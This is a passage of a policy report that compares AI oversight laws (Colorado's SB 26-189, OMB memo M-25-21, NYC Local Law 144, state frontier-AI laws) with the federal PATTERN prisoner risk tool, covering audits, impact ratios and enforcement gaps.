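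Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It mostly requires notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the attorney general must write rules on the disclosures by the day the law takes effect, which leaves companies little time to study them.

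Fred Cloud had no access to human review when he told a court that the Bureau had wrongly given him two points for a history of violence. A reviewer with his file could have settled the matter quickly. Reviewers could also have caught many of the mistakes staff made when adding up scores by hand. But they could not have found the errors in the developers' code, because a prisoner's total could be correct under the official points even when those points were wrong. The yearly review exposed those errors. Colorado has kept human review, which the First Step Act lacks, but dropped the yearly review.

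### Federal agencies and PATTERN's own entry

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies directly to PATTERN. It requires agencies to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration issued it to replace a 2024 Biden administration memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of work by advocates, companies and academics, which first produced the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The ideas have lasted through a change of president, but OMB can still rewrite or withdraw a memorandum without asking Congress.

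The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists the safeguards, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, and continuing checks on performance and harm. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds human oversight, training, and remedies or appeals for people affected by decisions. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing an underperforming system until it complies, and to stop using any system whose risks they cannot properly reduce.

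An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would, for example, increase overall risk or hold up critical operations. The officer must certify waivers every year, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, and agencies must publish them with reasons. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. The officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so this resembles the arrangement for PATTERN, where the Attorney General decides whether the Attorney General's own tool needs revision.

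The Justice Department's AI inventory for 2025 lists PATTERN. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that it is one of 114 entries, out of 315, that the department marked as high-impact. The entry describes PATTERN as "agentic" AI, a term for systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence, and says its use began in July 2025. Neither detail fits PATTERN, which adds up 15 numbers and has been used in federal prisons since January 2020. The inventory describes only three other entries as agentic.

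The entry comes from what FedScoop calls the department's "Office of Justice," probably the Office of Justice Programs, which includes the National Institute of Justice. It may describe new research on PATTERN rather than its use to score people in prison. The Bureau of Prisons separately reported using AI to predict reoffending by current prisoners, and that entry could describe the actual tool. If instead someone filled in the form wrongly, the department has misdescribed one of its best-documented algorithms in the inventory meant to tell the public what AI it uses. A reader who knew PATTERN only from the inventory would look for the wrong dangers.

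The high-impact label still matters because it triggers the OMB memorandum's requirement for remedies or appeals. The First Step Act provides no appeal from a score, so the memorandum in some ways imposes stronger duties toward prisoners. Prisoners probably cannot enforce it in court, though, because it is an instruction to agencies.

When the department published the inventory, the FBI had not completed the required risk steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses, according to another FedScoop story. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that other parts of the department had not finished their assessments either. None of them was late yet, because agencies had until April 2026. FEDagent also noted that the department had left some information out of the inventory under its information-sharing restrictions.

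Even the yearly inventory may be temporary. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 put it into law but, as enacted, required it for only five years, the same limit Congress set for the First Step Act's reports.

### What happened to New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force the longest of the four, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, calls it one of the first laws anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

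The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of violations could in theory cost more than half a million dollars.

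The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the selection rate, the share of candidates the tool passes, by the rate of the most successful group. A ratio of 1 means the group did as well as any other. The next table applies this method to the PATTERN scores of men released in fiscal 2019, counting a minimum or low rating on the general scale as selection. The last column repeats the yearly review's comparison with white men who had the same score.

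| Group | Selected | Impact ratio | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 74% | 1.00 | 9.3 points lower |
| White | 62% | 0.84 | – |
| Hispanic | 61% | 0.82 | 4.3 points lower |
| Black | 41% | 0.55 | 6.6 points lower |
| Native American | 35% | 0.47 | 12.5 points higher |

American regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 in hiring as a warning sign, so PATTERN's ratios for Black and Native American men would raise concern. But the city's audit would not show that the scale underestimates reoffending by Native American men and overestimates it for Asian men, the group with the best ratio. The audit measures differential impact, while the First Step Act's review mainly measures differential prediction, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. The city does not require an auditor to check whether the tool predicts anything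 useful about job performance.

The law does not set a failing ratio. According to the city's FAQ, it requires no specific action after an audit, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than one in twenty of these employers had posted an audit, though the law may not have covered all of them.

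The true compliance rate could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it. An employer without a posted audit may have no automated tool, may have one that falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose result is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets that test. If recruiters give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, the law doesn't cover the tool, and the employer does not have to tell anybody.

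Publishing is also a risk, because a low impact ratio on a company website could help a rejected candidate build a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine. If the chance of a fine is small, an employer's lawyer is likely to advise against publishing.

The chance does seem to have been small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective." They checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department would still have to prove these violations, but a gap that large suggests its reviewers were missing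 things an auditor could see from the outside.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the causes that the auditors identified: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little enforcement on the department's own initiative, and weak checks of the bias audits that employers posted. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. In those cases, applicants often do not know that a tool screened them, so they cannot complain, and a department that mostly waits for complaints will find few violations.

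The department accepted most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better complaint lines and more inspections should help, but employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A register of every tool in use, with the employer's reason for treating it as outside the law, would let an inspector challenge that reason. Local Law 144 has no such register. The First Step Act did not need one, since it names the one system it covers and requires the Attorney General to test it. Even when a report was overdue, it was clear which report was missing.

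### How far the comparison carries

PATTERN was easier to study than commercial AI, partly because it hardly changes. Its latest validation came out at least four years and ten months after the people it covered had left prison, but the results were still useful because the tool was nearly the same. A company that replaced its model twice a year would have gone through about ten models in that time, and the results would describe one that was no longer in use. Such a company could not rely mainly on yearly tests of the final outcome. It would have to test each version before switching to it, using measures that produce results in weeks.

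Local Law 144 ties its audit to the calendar. It does not expressly require a new audit when a vendor updates an audited tool, although the update may change whom the tool selects.

Measuring outcomes is a harder problem. Nearly everyone leaves federal prison eventually, so researchers can find out what happened to people at every risk level and count both kinds of error. Employers never see how rejected candidates would have done, so they cannot measure how many good ones a hiring tool turned away. A general-purpose chatbot has no single outcome to measure, because one person uses it to write a letter and another to check a symptom. The methods that exposed PATTERN's disparities would work for some AI systems, such as tools that predict missed loan payments, but only partly, because lenders also have no repayment records for the people they refuse.

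Records for commercial tools are also scattered. The Justice Department has PATTERN itself, the prisoners' files and access to arrest data. With a commercial hiring tool, the vendor knows how the model works, while thousands of employers each hold some of the results. The EU Act tries to address this by having users report what they learn to the provider. But according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring should not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement users, which matters for a tool like PATTERN. A vendor selling to police might therefore lack the evidence it needs to notice a fault.

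However, several of PATTERN's failures, such as using the scores for a new purpose without testing them for it and counting people on waiting lists as enrolled, had little to do with prediction. Any organization that buys software can make the same mistakes. A product with thousands of customers creates more opportunities for these mistakes and makes them harder to find, because an inspector would have to check each customer's settings.

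Problems will be harder to detect in a changing commercial model than in a fixed scale with 15 public items, but they won't necessarily take longer to repair. Repairing the scale took more than 15 months, which depended less on the tool than on the department that owned it. A vendor can send a corrected model to all its customers in a day without waiting for an Attorney General's approval, and the threat of fines and lawsuits gives it a reason to hurry. Fines put little pressure on a federal department, which would pay them with public money. But the threat works only if enforcement is likely, which New York City's employers had reason to doubt.

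The comparison is weakest for the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, which now have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws mostly aim at rare disasters, and an auditor cannot calculate an error rate for a disaster that has not happened. The auditor instead has to check whether the company takes the precautions it promised, which is closer to GAO's audits of federal prisons than to the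 yearly validations.
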